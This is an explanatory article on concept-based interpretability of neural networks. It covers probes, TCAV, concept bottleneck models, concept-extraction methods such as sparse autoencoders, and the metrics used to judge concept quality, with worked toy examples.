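# Whether human-chosen and automatically found concepts are useful to neural networks, and how concept quality is judged

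## What counts as a concept inside a network, and four ways it can be useful

Concept-based interpretability is research that explains neural networks in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped", "past tense" or "bone spur". A neural network turns an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (the name of a species, the next word) through a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, and no programmer writes "striped" into it. Researchers can choose a concept in advance and search the network for it, or they can run an algorithm that finds patterns in the network's internal numbers, then interpret those patterns. They disagree about whether either method finds concepts that the network uses in its computation, partly because the words "concept" and "useful" are used loosely.

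### Activations, neurons and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. Each position in the list corresponds to one neuron.

A toy bird classifier has a layer of three neurons. A photograph of a yellow-bellied bird produces the activation (2, 1, 0), and a photograph of a grey-bellied bird produces (0, 1, 2). The first neuron is higher for the yellow belly and the third is higher for the grey one, so both can help measure belly colour. A direction combines the neurons by giving each one a weight and adding up the weighted activations. With the weights (0.8, 0, −0.6), the yellow-bellied bird scores 0.8 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 1.6, and the grey-bellied bird scores −1.2. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the others are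 0. Here, "unit" means whatever a researcher matches to a concept, whether a neuron or a direction.

Directions came into favour because single neurons are often hard to interpret, as many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, build on one proposed cause, superposition. A layer of three neurons has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. But if most inputs involve only a few concepts at a time, the layer can represent more than three concepts by using directions that aren't at right angles. The concepts then interfere with one another somewhat, and each neuron helps represent several of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models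 as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### What researchers mean by "concept"

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) conceded that a precise definition of a concept "is not easy" and listed desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for the correct prediction.

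Other writers define concepts in different ways. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) collects several definitions. One, quoted from a survey by Eleonora Poeta and others, describes a concept as a high-level feature of the input that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision. Another, the most common in the field, includes any notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". In knowledge representation, which deals with logic and reasoning, a concept is a logical predicate characterized by its relations to other predicates. For instance, the presence of a head implies the presence of a person. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different contexts and may have no natural human description.

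In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) sort concepts by where they come from. They list four kinds: attributes that people define ("beak"); clusters of similar samples that a network has learned (green birds); prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them (the pattern of a hooked beak); and phrases from a text description of a class ("a bird with bright feathers").

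The choice of definition settles some questions before any experiment. If a concept must matter to the network's decision, then the network uses all its concepts by definition, and a property it encodes but never uses does not count as one. Requiring a concept to have a description in words means that no algorithm can discover a concept without one. The broad definition of Barez and colleagues allows evidence to answer both questions, but it also admits concepts that nobody may ever understand.

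In practice, most methods work with something more concrete. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that represents the activations of inputs relevant to that concept. A claim about "yellow belly" therefore involves a phrase, a set of example photographs and a vector. The claim can fail because the photographs share more than the phrase describes, such as leaves in the background. It can also fail because the vector separates these particular photographs from others by an accident of the sample.

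### Methods that start from a chosen concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matches single units in a trained image classifier to labelled regions of images. The researchers assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them exact to the pixel, and ran every image through the classifier. Each unit studied repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, which gives a coarse map of where it responds. For each unit, they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its responses exceed, enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold. They scored the match between that region and each label by dividing the area the two share by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the dataset. If a unit's regions and the label "belly"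 together cover 300 pixels and share 60, the score is 0.2.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept when this score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold, and they give the unit its best-scoring label. They report that changing the threshold alters how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. The list of labels is a more serious limit, because a unit that responds consistently to something missing from Broden still scores badly.

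A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations of a whole layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the procedure formally. Let $f$ be the original network and $f_l(x)$ its activation at layer $l$ for an input $x$. Researchers leave $f$ unchanged, collect its activations on a second dataset with labels $z$ for the property, and train a probe $g$ to predict $z$ from $f_l(x)$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ judges the sentiment of a text and $g$ predicts parts of speech. Success on held-out examples indicates that the activations contain information about the property. Researchers still worry about how much of this success is due to $g$ itself, because a complex probe can memorise patterns in its training data. Many therefore prefer linear probes.

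Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took a linear classifier of this kind one step further. To study "striped" in a network that recognises zebras, an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The next step measures how the network's score for a class changes when the activation moves slightly along that vector:

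$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$ at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activation into a score for class $k$. The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists how fast that score rises as each neuron rises. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's inputs for which the result is positive:

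$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs with a positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of class-}k\text{ inputs}}$$

In the toy classifier, suppose the CAV for "yellow belly" is (0.8, 0, −0.6). Suppose also that, for one photograph, the goldfinch score rises by 1 for each unit of the first neuron and does not depend on the other two. The gradient is then (1, 0, 0), and its dot product with the CAV is 0.8, so the photograph counts as positive. If 40 of 50 goldfinch photographs count as positive, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each effect, so large and tiny effects count equally.

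Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) need no search for concepts, because their designers build the concepts in. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer of a network to have exactly one neuron per concept. The first part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input $x$, and the second part, $f$, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. One of their datasets has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

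Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training. Independent training trains the two parts separately, and the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training trains both parts at once on the sum of the error in the answer and $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts, so a small $\lambda$ lets the concept neurons deviate from their labels where that improves the answer. After training, a user can edit a concept by hand and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist who thinks that the "bone spur" in an x-ray is an artefact can set that value to zero. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes the model's estimate of a concept, so it does not show what would happen if the bone spur itself were absent.

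### Methods that extract concepts from activations

All of these methods need someone to supply the concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish concepts that go into a task from concepts that come out of it. A concept that comes out may already be familiar, but the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the one, among thousands, that mattered.

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE ("automated concept-based explanation"), takes a trained image classifier and some pictures of one class, 50 in their experiments. It cuts each picture into segments at three resolutions, to catch textures, parts and whole objects, and resizes each segment to fit the network's input. It then runs the segments through the network, uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group those with similar activations, and discards segments far from the centre of their group. Each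 remaining group is a candidate concept, and its TCAV score measures its importance. ACE can find concepts that nobody would have thought to test. For the class "basketball", it ranked the players' jerseys as more important than the ball.

ACE assigns each segment to a single group, although one patch of a photograph may show both feathers and a branch. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, replaced clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. They take rectangular crops of images, stack the $n$ activations into a table $A$ with one row per crop, and look for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes close to it:

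$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}, \quad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. These amounts are never negative, so each crop is represented as a sum of parts. When a concept looks muddled, CRAFT splits it into sub-concepts by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer on the images that contain it. It estimates each concept's importance with Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis of how much of the variation in an output comes from varying that concept. It also draws a heat map for each concept, showing where it appears in the image. *FACE* (2025), which presents a successor method, objects that CRAFT factorises the activations alone and so does not ensure that the rebuilt activations lead to the same predictions as the originals. The new method therefore uses the original predictions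 to supervise the extraction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for language models. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of strengths $c$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\mathsf T} c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

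ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows $f_i$ of the matrix $M$ are the learned directions, and each of them, with its strength $c_i$, makes up one latent. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. For the toy activation (2, 1, 0), suppose that only two of the SAE's many latents are active, one with direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) and strength 2, the other with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 1.5. Their sum is (1.6, 0.9, 0), so the squared error is 0.17 and the loss is 0.17 + 3.5α. A third active latent would lower the loss only if it reduced the error by more than it added to the second term. Newer variants control sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

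Latents are named after they are found. Cunningham and colleagues give a language model some texts on which a latent is active and have it write a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". The language model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The correlation between the predicted and true activations is the latent's interpretability score.

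*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that all these algorithms approximate a table of activations by the product of a table of amounts and a table of directions, and that they differ in the constraint they impose. K-means allows each input exactly one concept, non-negative factorisation forbids negative amounts, and an SAE limits how many amounts can differ from zero. Found concepts therefore depend partly on human choices, because a researcher who changes the constraint gets different concepts from the same network. The standard SAE loss has no term for the network's final answer or for human understanding, so researchers need separate evidence that sparse reconstruction produces latents that matter to either.

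### Four senses of "useful"

Someone who calls a concept useful may mean that the activations contain it, that the network uses it, that a network performs better when its designers make it use the concept, or that the concept helps people understand or steer the network. An example is the concept "yellow belly" for a network that classifies bird species.

Suppose a probe predicts "yellow belly" from a network's activations with 95% accuracy. This is a correlational result, like those of Network Dissection. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether a property is present in a model's representations, from causal probes, which test how the model uses it. High accuracy can mislead even about presence. In the bird data of Koh and colleagues, a majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attributes, so the species determines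 the label "yellow belly". A probe can then score well by detecting anything that identifies the species, such as the bill, even if nothing in the activations is specific to bellies.

Finding a concept with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it, because the probe is trained separately and, as Belinkov points out, the network's original task plays no part in that training. In the toy classifier, the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6) separates yellow bellies from grey ones. If the gradient of the goldfinch score is (0.6, 1, 0.8), their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A small step along the yellow-belly direction then doesn't change the goldfinch score, even though a probe would easily find the concept.

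Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by removing or altering the concept's direction and observing how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses, which causal interventions or other methods must then confirm. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing SAE latents that mattered to both a probe and the model's output changed the model's behaviour far more than removing latents that mattered to the probe alone. TCAV falls between probing and intervention. Its derivative runs through the network's own later layers, so it captures more than a correlation, but it describes the effect of a very small change along a vector that may also represent leafy backgrounds.

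Some philosophers would make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents a property only if it uses the information its activations carry about that property to perform a given task. The paper objects that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about what a system represents less general. A network that doesn't use its information about "yellow belly" when naming species might use it when describing plumage.

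The third sense concerns a different network, one designed to make its predictions through the concept. To test this kind of usefulness, researchers train a CBM and an ordinary network on the same data and compare their accuracy. Belly colour could be useful in a bottleneck even if the ordinary classifier doesn't use it. It could also be one of many cues that the ordinary classifier uses, and if most of those cues have no names, a bottleneck limited to the named ones would lose accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that their CBMs matched the ordinary network on knee x-rays and were somewhat less accurate on birds. Neither result shows what the ordinary network does internally. A CBM's accuracy can also make its concepts look better than they are, because the number in the "yellow belly" position may carry information about the species that has nothing to do with bellies, a fault researchers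 call leakage.

Human studies and comparisons on practical tasks can test whether a concept helps people. A birdwatcher who knows that the classifier relies on yellow bellies can predict that it will fail on a drab young bird, and in a CBM can correct the concept's value by hand. If the classifier does not rely on yellow bellies, most people would still accept "because of the yellow belly" as an explanation, but it would be wrong. Conversely, a latent may strongly affect the output but respond to a blend of colour, blur and twig that nobody has a word for.

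In practice, how a concept can be useful depends on what people know at the start. Peng and colleagues distinguish acting on a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from discovering an unknown one, such as which properties of a headline predict that readers will click on it. A few hundred labelled texts and a linear probe may be enough to detect mentions of dogs, but nobody can label headlines for an unknown property until a person or an algorithm has proposed one.

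## How concept quality is scored, and where the scores disagree

Detecting mentions of dogs requires a unit that misses few of them, while finding an unknown property of headlines requires a unit whose examples visibly have something in common. Researchers score these and many other qualities separately, and a unit can do very well on one score and badly on another. Some popular scores barely change when a concept's labels are badly wrong, so researchers have begun to test the scores themselves.

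### Two units that detect stripes

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show something striped. Unit A fires on 10 images, all of them striped. Unit B fires on 180 images, 90 of them striped. (A unit "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses.) Let TP be the number of striped images on which a unit fires, FP the number of other images on which it fires, and FN the number of striped images on which it stays silent. Four common scores combine these counts:

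$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

| Score | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Intersection over union | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Unit A is the better choice for collecting clean examples of stripes, or for triggering an action that has serious consequences when it is wrong. Unit B is better for a filter that has to catch as many cases as possible. A person can look through its 180 images and throw out the 90 mistakes, but finding the 90 striped images that Unit A missed means searching the other 990. Unit B is also the more informative unit to remove when testing whether the network relies on stripes. Unit A does not activate on 90 of the 100 striped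 images, so removing it changes little on those images even if the network relies heavily on stripes.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low when either is low. Intersection over union is the overlap score that Network Dissection computes over pixels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that these two scores always rank units in the same order, because F1 equals twice the overlap divided by one plus the overlap. Network Dissection's overlap threshold of 0.04 therefore corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. Both scores weight false alarms and misses equally, so they suit only users for whom the two errors are equally bad.

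Accuracy, the share of all images that the unit classifies correctly, is slightly higher for Unit A. It is a poor measure here because a unit that never fired would score 0.90.

Not all papers use these names the same way. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activation as the thing to predict and the concept as the prediction, which swaps the two kinds of error. Their "recall" is precision as the term is used here, and their "precision" is sensitivity.

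### Selectivity and purity

The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on its best class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average activation on all the others, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. The index compares a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most with its mean activation on all other classes, dividing the difference by the sum. For example, means of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one class. According to the paper, a unit can carry a little information about every class and still get a low score.

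If firing counts as 1 and not firing as 0, Unit A averages 0.10 on striped images and 0 on the rest, so its selectivity is 1. Unit B averages 0.90 and 0.10, so its selectivity is 0.8. The index doesn't reflect how many striped images Unit A misses, because dividing by the sum removes the scale of the response. Another common score, the difference between the means, ranks Unit B higher, at 0.80 against 0.10 for Unit A.

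Other papers compute selectivity in ways that give different numbers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) measures how far a single class accounts for the images that activate a neuron most, weighting each image by its activation. *ConceptTracer* (2026) divides a neuron's mutual information with one concept by the total over all concepts on the list. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the list contained only "striped" and "spotted", a neuron with values of 0.2 and 0.1 for them would have a selectivity of 0.67 for "striped". Adding "zebra", with a value of 0.2, would lower that to 0.40 even though the neuron had not changed, so scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

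Selectivity has an unrelated meaning for probes, where it is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on arbitrarily assigned labels. A low value suggests that the probe can memorise almost anything, but does not show whether any unit specialises.

Purity is the share of a unit's firings, or of a cluster's members, that belong to the most common concept among them. Unlike precision, it doesn't require naming the concept first. If 90 of Unit B's images showed stripes and the other 90 showed many unrelated things, its purity would be 0.50. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models also call a concept's score pure when it carries no information about other concepts beyond what the true labels carry. Impurity in this sense is close to leakage.

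### Scores for whole sets of concepts

A collection of concepts can have gaps even if each member is excellent. Coverage measures how much of a list of known concepts the units detect. The difficulty is getting a list that a good set of units ought to match. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, took theirs from board games. They trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess or Othello from transcripts of moves. At any moment in a chess game, each of 768 statements such as "there is a white knight on f3" is definitely true or false (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece). Their score finds the latent that best detects each statement and averages the results:

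$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $G$ is the list of statements, and under $\phi_{i,t}$, latent $i$ counts as firing when its activation exceeds the fraction $t$ of its maximum. The score is an average, so a coverage of 0.5 may mean that half the statements have perfect detectors or that all of them have mediocre ones.

Karvonen and colleagues paired coverage with a second score, board reconstruction. They looked for latents that indicate a particular piece on a particular square with a precision of at least 0.95, then predicted each piece whenever any of its latents fired. On chess, the best SAE results were 0.85 for reconstruction and 0.48 for coverage. The scores can differ because a latent that responds to a common arrangement of pieces is a precise sign of every piece in it, but misses those pieces in other arrangements.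 Similarly, if ten copies of Unit A each fired on a different tenth of the striped images, the best single copy would have an F1 of 0.18, but together the ten would find every striped image with no false positives.

Karvonen and colleagues also measured two reference points on chess. SAEs trained on a network with random weights reached only 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction, so the higher scores depend on what the network learned. Linear probes reached 0.98 on both, so the network's activations held more information about the board than the SAE latents captured. Like Network Dissection's labels, though, these scores leave out anything that isn't on the researchers' list. Some authors also use "coverage" to mean a single unit's sensitivity, which is the share of one concept's examples that the unit detects.

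Completeness measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when the concepts are the only information available. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, compute how closely an activation aligns with each concept direction and discard weak alignments. A small added network with 500 hidden neurons then tries to rebuild the activation from these concept scores, and the original network's later layers, left unchanged, produce the answer. The completeness score is

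$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy that the concepts alone allow. If the model is right 90% of the time, chance is 10% and the concepts alone give 74%, completeness is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80.

Yeh and colleagues point out that a set of important concepts may be incomplete, since ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a prediction unexplained. They also give an example in which adding the last concept raises completeness from 0 to 1. A model receives several independent yes-or-no concepts, each present half the time, and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can still only guess, so the completeness of those concepts is 0. To divide the credit, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory that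 averages what each concept adds to different subsets of the others. In this example every concept gets an equal share.

The completeness score counts correct answers, so two models that are each right 90% of the time count as equivalent even if they err on different images. It also doesn't measure whether the concepts are meaningful, and even random concepts can give good accuracy in bottleneck models.

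Sparsity is usually the average number of latents active on one input, written $L_0$. Fewer active latents make explanations shorter. Researchers weigh sparsity against how well the rebuilt activations preserve the network's performance, but SAEs can differ in ways these two measures don't capture. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on both measures, but the larger ones scored better on coverage and reconstruction.

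### Whether a concept's examples belong together

Ghorbani and colleagues require a concept to be meaningful, coherent and important. To test coherence, they showed about 30 participants sets of six images, five from one concept and one intruder. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from the hand-labelled Broden dataset.

In a test of whether ACE's concepts are meaningful, 30 people chose between four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. People recognised that the segments belonged together far more reliably than they agreed on a name. Because ACE removes outliers before anyone sees a cluster, these tests assess only the examples it kept, not the instances it missed.

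Human tests are slow, and labelled object parts can replace them only for concepts that someone has labelled. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, therefore use a second vision network, DINOv2, to judge whether a concept's examples look alike. Their C² score takes four steps:

1. For image $I$ and concept $k$, make a map $A_k(I,p)$ of how much each pixel $p$ contributes to the concept's activation, scaled to add up to 1.
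2. Average DINOv2's description of each pixel, $H(I)_p$, using those contributions as weights: $E_k(I) = \sum_p A_k(I,p)\,H(I)_p$.
3. Compare these averages for every pair of different images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way. Images that activate the concept strongly get larger weights $S_k$:

$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \ne J} S_k(I)\,S_k(J)\,\cos\big(E_k(I),E_k(J)\big)$$

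4. Average over all concepts and subtract the consistency of a "random concept", which highlights random regions.

The subtraction matters when methods differ in the images they cover. Random regions had a consistency of about 0.0005 across all of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but about 0.40 within a single class. Without the subtraction, a method that extracts separate concepts for each class would score well simply because images in the same class look alike.

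FaCT is an image classifier that routes its computation through SAE latents. In one comparison, its concepts had a C² score of 0.37, against 0.09 for the individual channels of the underlying network. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the score with ratings from 38 people, the rank correlation was positive for every participant and exceeded 0.7 for 20 of them. However, participants rated the concepts' interpretability, which is not quite the same as consistency. The score uses only the top 5% of activating images for each concept (with a minimum of ten where available), so a unit like A could score very well.

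Stability across runs measures whether an algorithm finds the same concepts again after it starts from different random numbers. One common version matches each direction $d_i$ from one run with the most similar direction $d'_j$ from another:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\,\cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

A low value casts doubt on claims that the algorithm has found the network's own concepts, but a high value is weaker evidence for them, because an algorithm can return the same meaningless directions every time. The terminology also varies. In *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits explanations of medical images, "stability" means an explanation changes little when someone adds superficial artefacts to the image, and "consistency" means repeated analysis of an unchanged image gives the same result.

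### Latents that miss their own kind of example

Reading the texts on which an SAE latent fires doesn't show how often it fails to fire on similar texts. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets that activated a latent and had it write 10 new texts of the same kind. They left out any verbal description of the latent, because a poor description could make a good latent look insensitive. The score is the share of new texts on which the latent fires.

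They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they analysed, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among those, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. Most of the interpretable latents were therefore reliable, but the unreliable ones could not be identified from their interpretability scores, which had a correlation of 0.24 with sensitivity.

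To check whether the generated texts were bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters marked 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Mean sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a fixed size, SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once had higher sensitivity. Sparsity can cause misses through a known mechanism called feature absorption. For example, an SAE with one latent for mathematics and another for algebra can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the mathematics latent inactive on algebra texts.

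This can be true even though Karvonen and colleagues found that larger SAEs have better coverage. Coverage uses the best latent for each listed concept, while Tian and colleagues average over the latents they sample. Adding many narrow or unreliable latents can therefore improve the best match for a concept while lowering the average.

Tian and colleagues' figures also exclude rare latents and those that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these made up 79% of the sample for the largest SAE. Their method measures sensitivity to texts like a latent's own examples, and those examples may be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. If Unit A fired only on zebras, a generator given its examples would produce more zebra examples, and the unit could score close to 1 even though its sensitivity to "striped" is 0.10.

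### Importance to the network and agreement with people

Causal importance puts a number on the removal test:

$$\text{importance} = \text{output with the concept} - \text{output without it}$$

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the ranking of ACE's concepts by removing and restoring image segments. With only the five most important concepts restored, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so for those classes the concepts were usually enough without the shape of the whole object.

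A concept can be important without being selective. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from an earlier layer of their classifier, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because a handful of concepts contributed to every decision. Conversely, selective units may matter little. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing the most class-selective neurons from a trained image classifier did less damage than removing random ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting results from other studies and suggests that one reason is redundancy, since losing one unit may have little effect if others carry the same information. Experiments that alter selectivity during training avoid some of this ambiguity.

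Agreement with human perception concerns whether a model's concepts are where people see them. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, examined post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which convert a trained network into a bottleneck by measuring its activations along CAVs. Using photographs of birds, they took the $l$ concepts that contributed most to each prediction and computed two scores:

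$$\text{existence} = \frac{\text{top concepts present in the image}}{l} \qquad \text{location} = \frac{\text{top concepts with a heat map on the right body part}}{l}$$

The most important concept was present in only 49% of the test images, and in 55% of those that the model classified correctly. For one bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". The location results were worse. A heat map covering the most active twelfth of the image included the centre of the correct body part 13% of the time, and one covering half the image included it 59% of the time. Randomly placed regions of those sizes would include a given point about 8% and 50% of the time.

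A low existence score does not always indicate a fault, because the absence of a concept can be legitimate evidence. For example, a model may reasonably rule out a species because the bird has no white throat. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their measured strength alone, ignoring how the model weighted them, the top concept was present in 84% of images. So the model was often right about which concepts were present, but the concepts that most affected its answers were visible much less often. The use of absence as evidence does not explain the poor location scores.

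### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether a score can distinguish a correct description from a plainly wrong one. They started with a unit whose correct concept is known and a list of which inputs contain that concept, then introduced errors into the list in two ways.

The missing labels test erases each positive label with probability one half, so the concept becomes too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the expected number of positive labels doubles, so the concept becomes too broad. Each test recomputes the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and counts the units for which it falls by more than 0.001. A score passes if it falls by that much for more than 90% of units in every version of the test.

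The stripes example shows why some scores fail. A perfect unit fires on all 100 striped images and on no others:

| Labels | Precision | Sensitivity | Intersection over union | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half missing (50) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Doubled (200) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The extra labels don't change precision, and the missing labels don't change sensitivity. Both change accuracy here, but the change shrinks as the concept becomes rarer. If only one image in 10,000 were striped, erasing half the "striped" labels would lower accuracy by only 0.00005. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this imbalance between inputs with and without the concept explains most of the failures. This is a serious problem for SAEs, because their training encourages latents to fire rarely.

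They ran the tests on simulated perfect units and on real ones from vision and language models. Of 18 scores, five passed:

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Failed with missing labels | Sensitivity, difference between mean activations |
| Failed with extra labels | Precision, area under the ROC curve (AUC), correlation on "top-and-random" samples |
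| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman (rank) correlation |

The remaining scores were variants of these or gave borderline results. The class selectivity index was not among the 18, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Removing half the labels of a very rare concept hardly raises a perfect detector's mean activation on the huge "rest" group, so the index stays close to 1.

Many human studies measure only precision, because they show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether a description fits them. A unit that fires only on cats and dogs would get a perfect score for "animal", even though it misses all other animals. The practice persists partly because nobody has to label inputs that don't activate the unit.

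Top-and-random sampling was meant to save effort without this bias. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 50 inputs, half taken from the unit's strongest activations and half drawn at random from the whole dataset. Ordinary correlation passes both tests, but correlation on such a sample does not. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled with it adds false labels to about 1% of the data, so 25 random inputs will usually include no false labels. The evaluator then has no evidence that the description is too broad.

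A second experiment used units with known concepts, mostly neurons in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives roughly 0. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 0.81 and precision only 0.67. Sensitivity scored 0.80, even though it had failed the missing labels test. A flawed score can still pick the right concept from a list when few of the alternatives are subsets of that concept.

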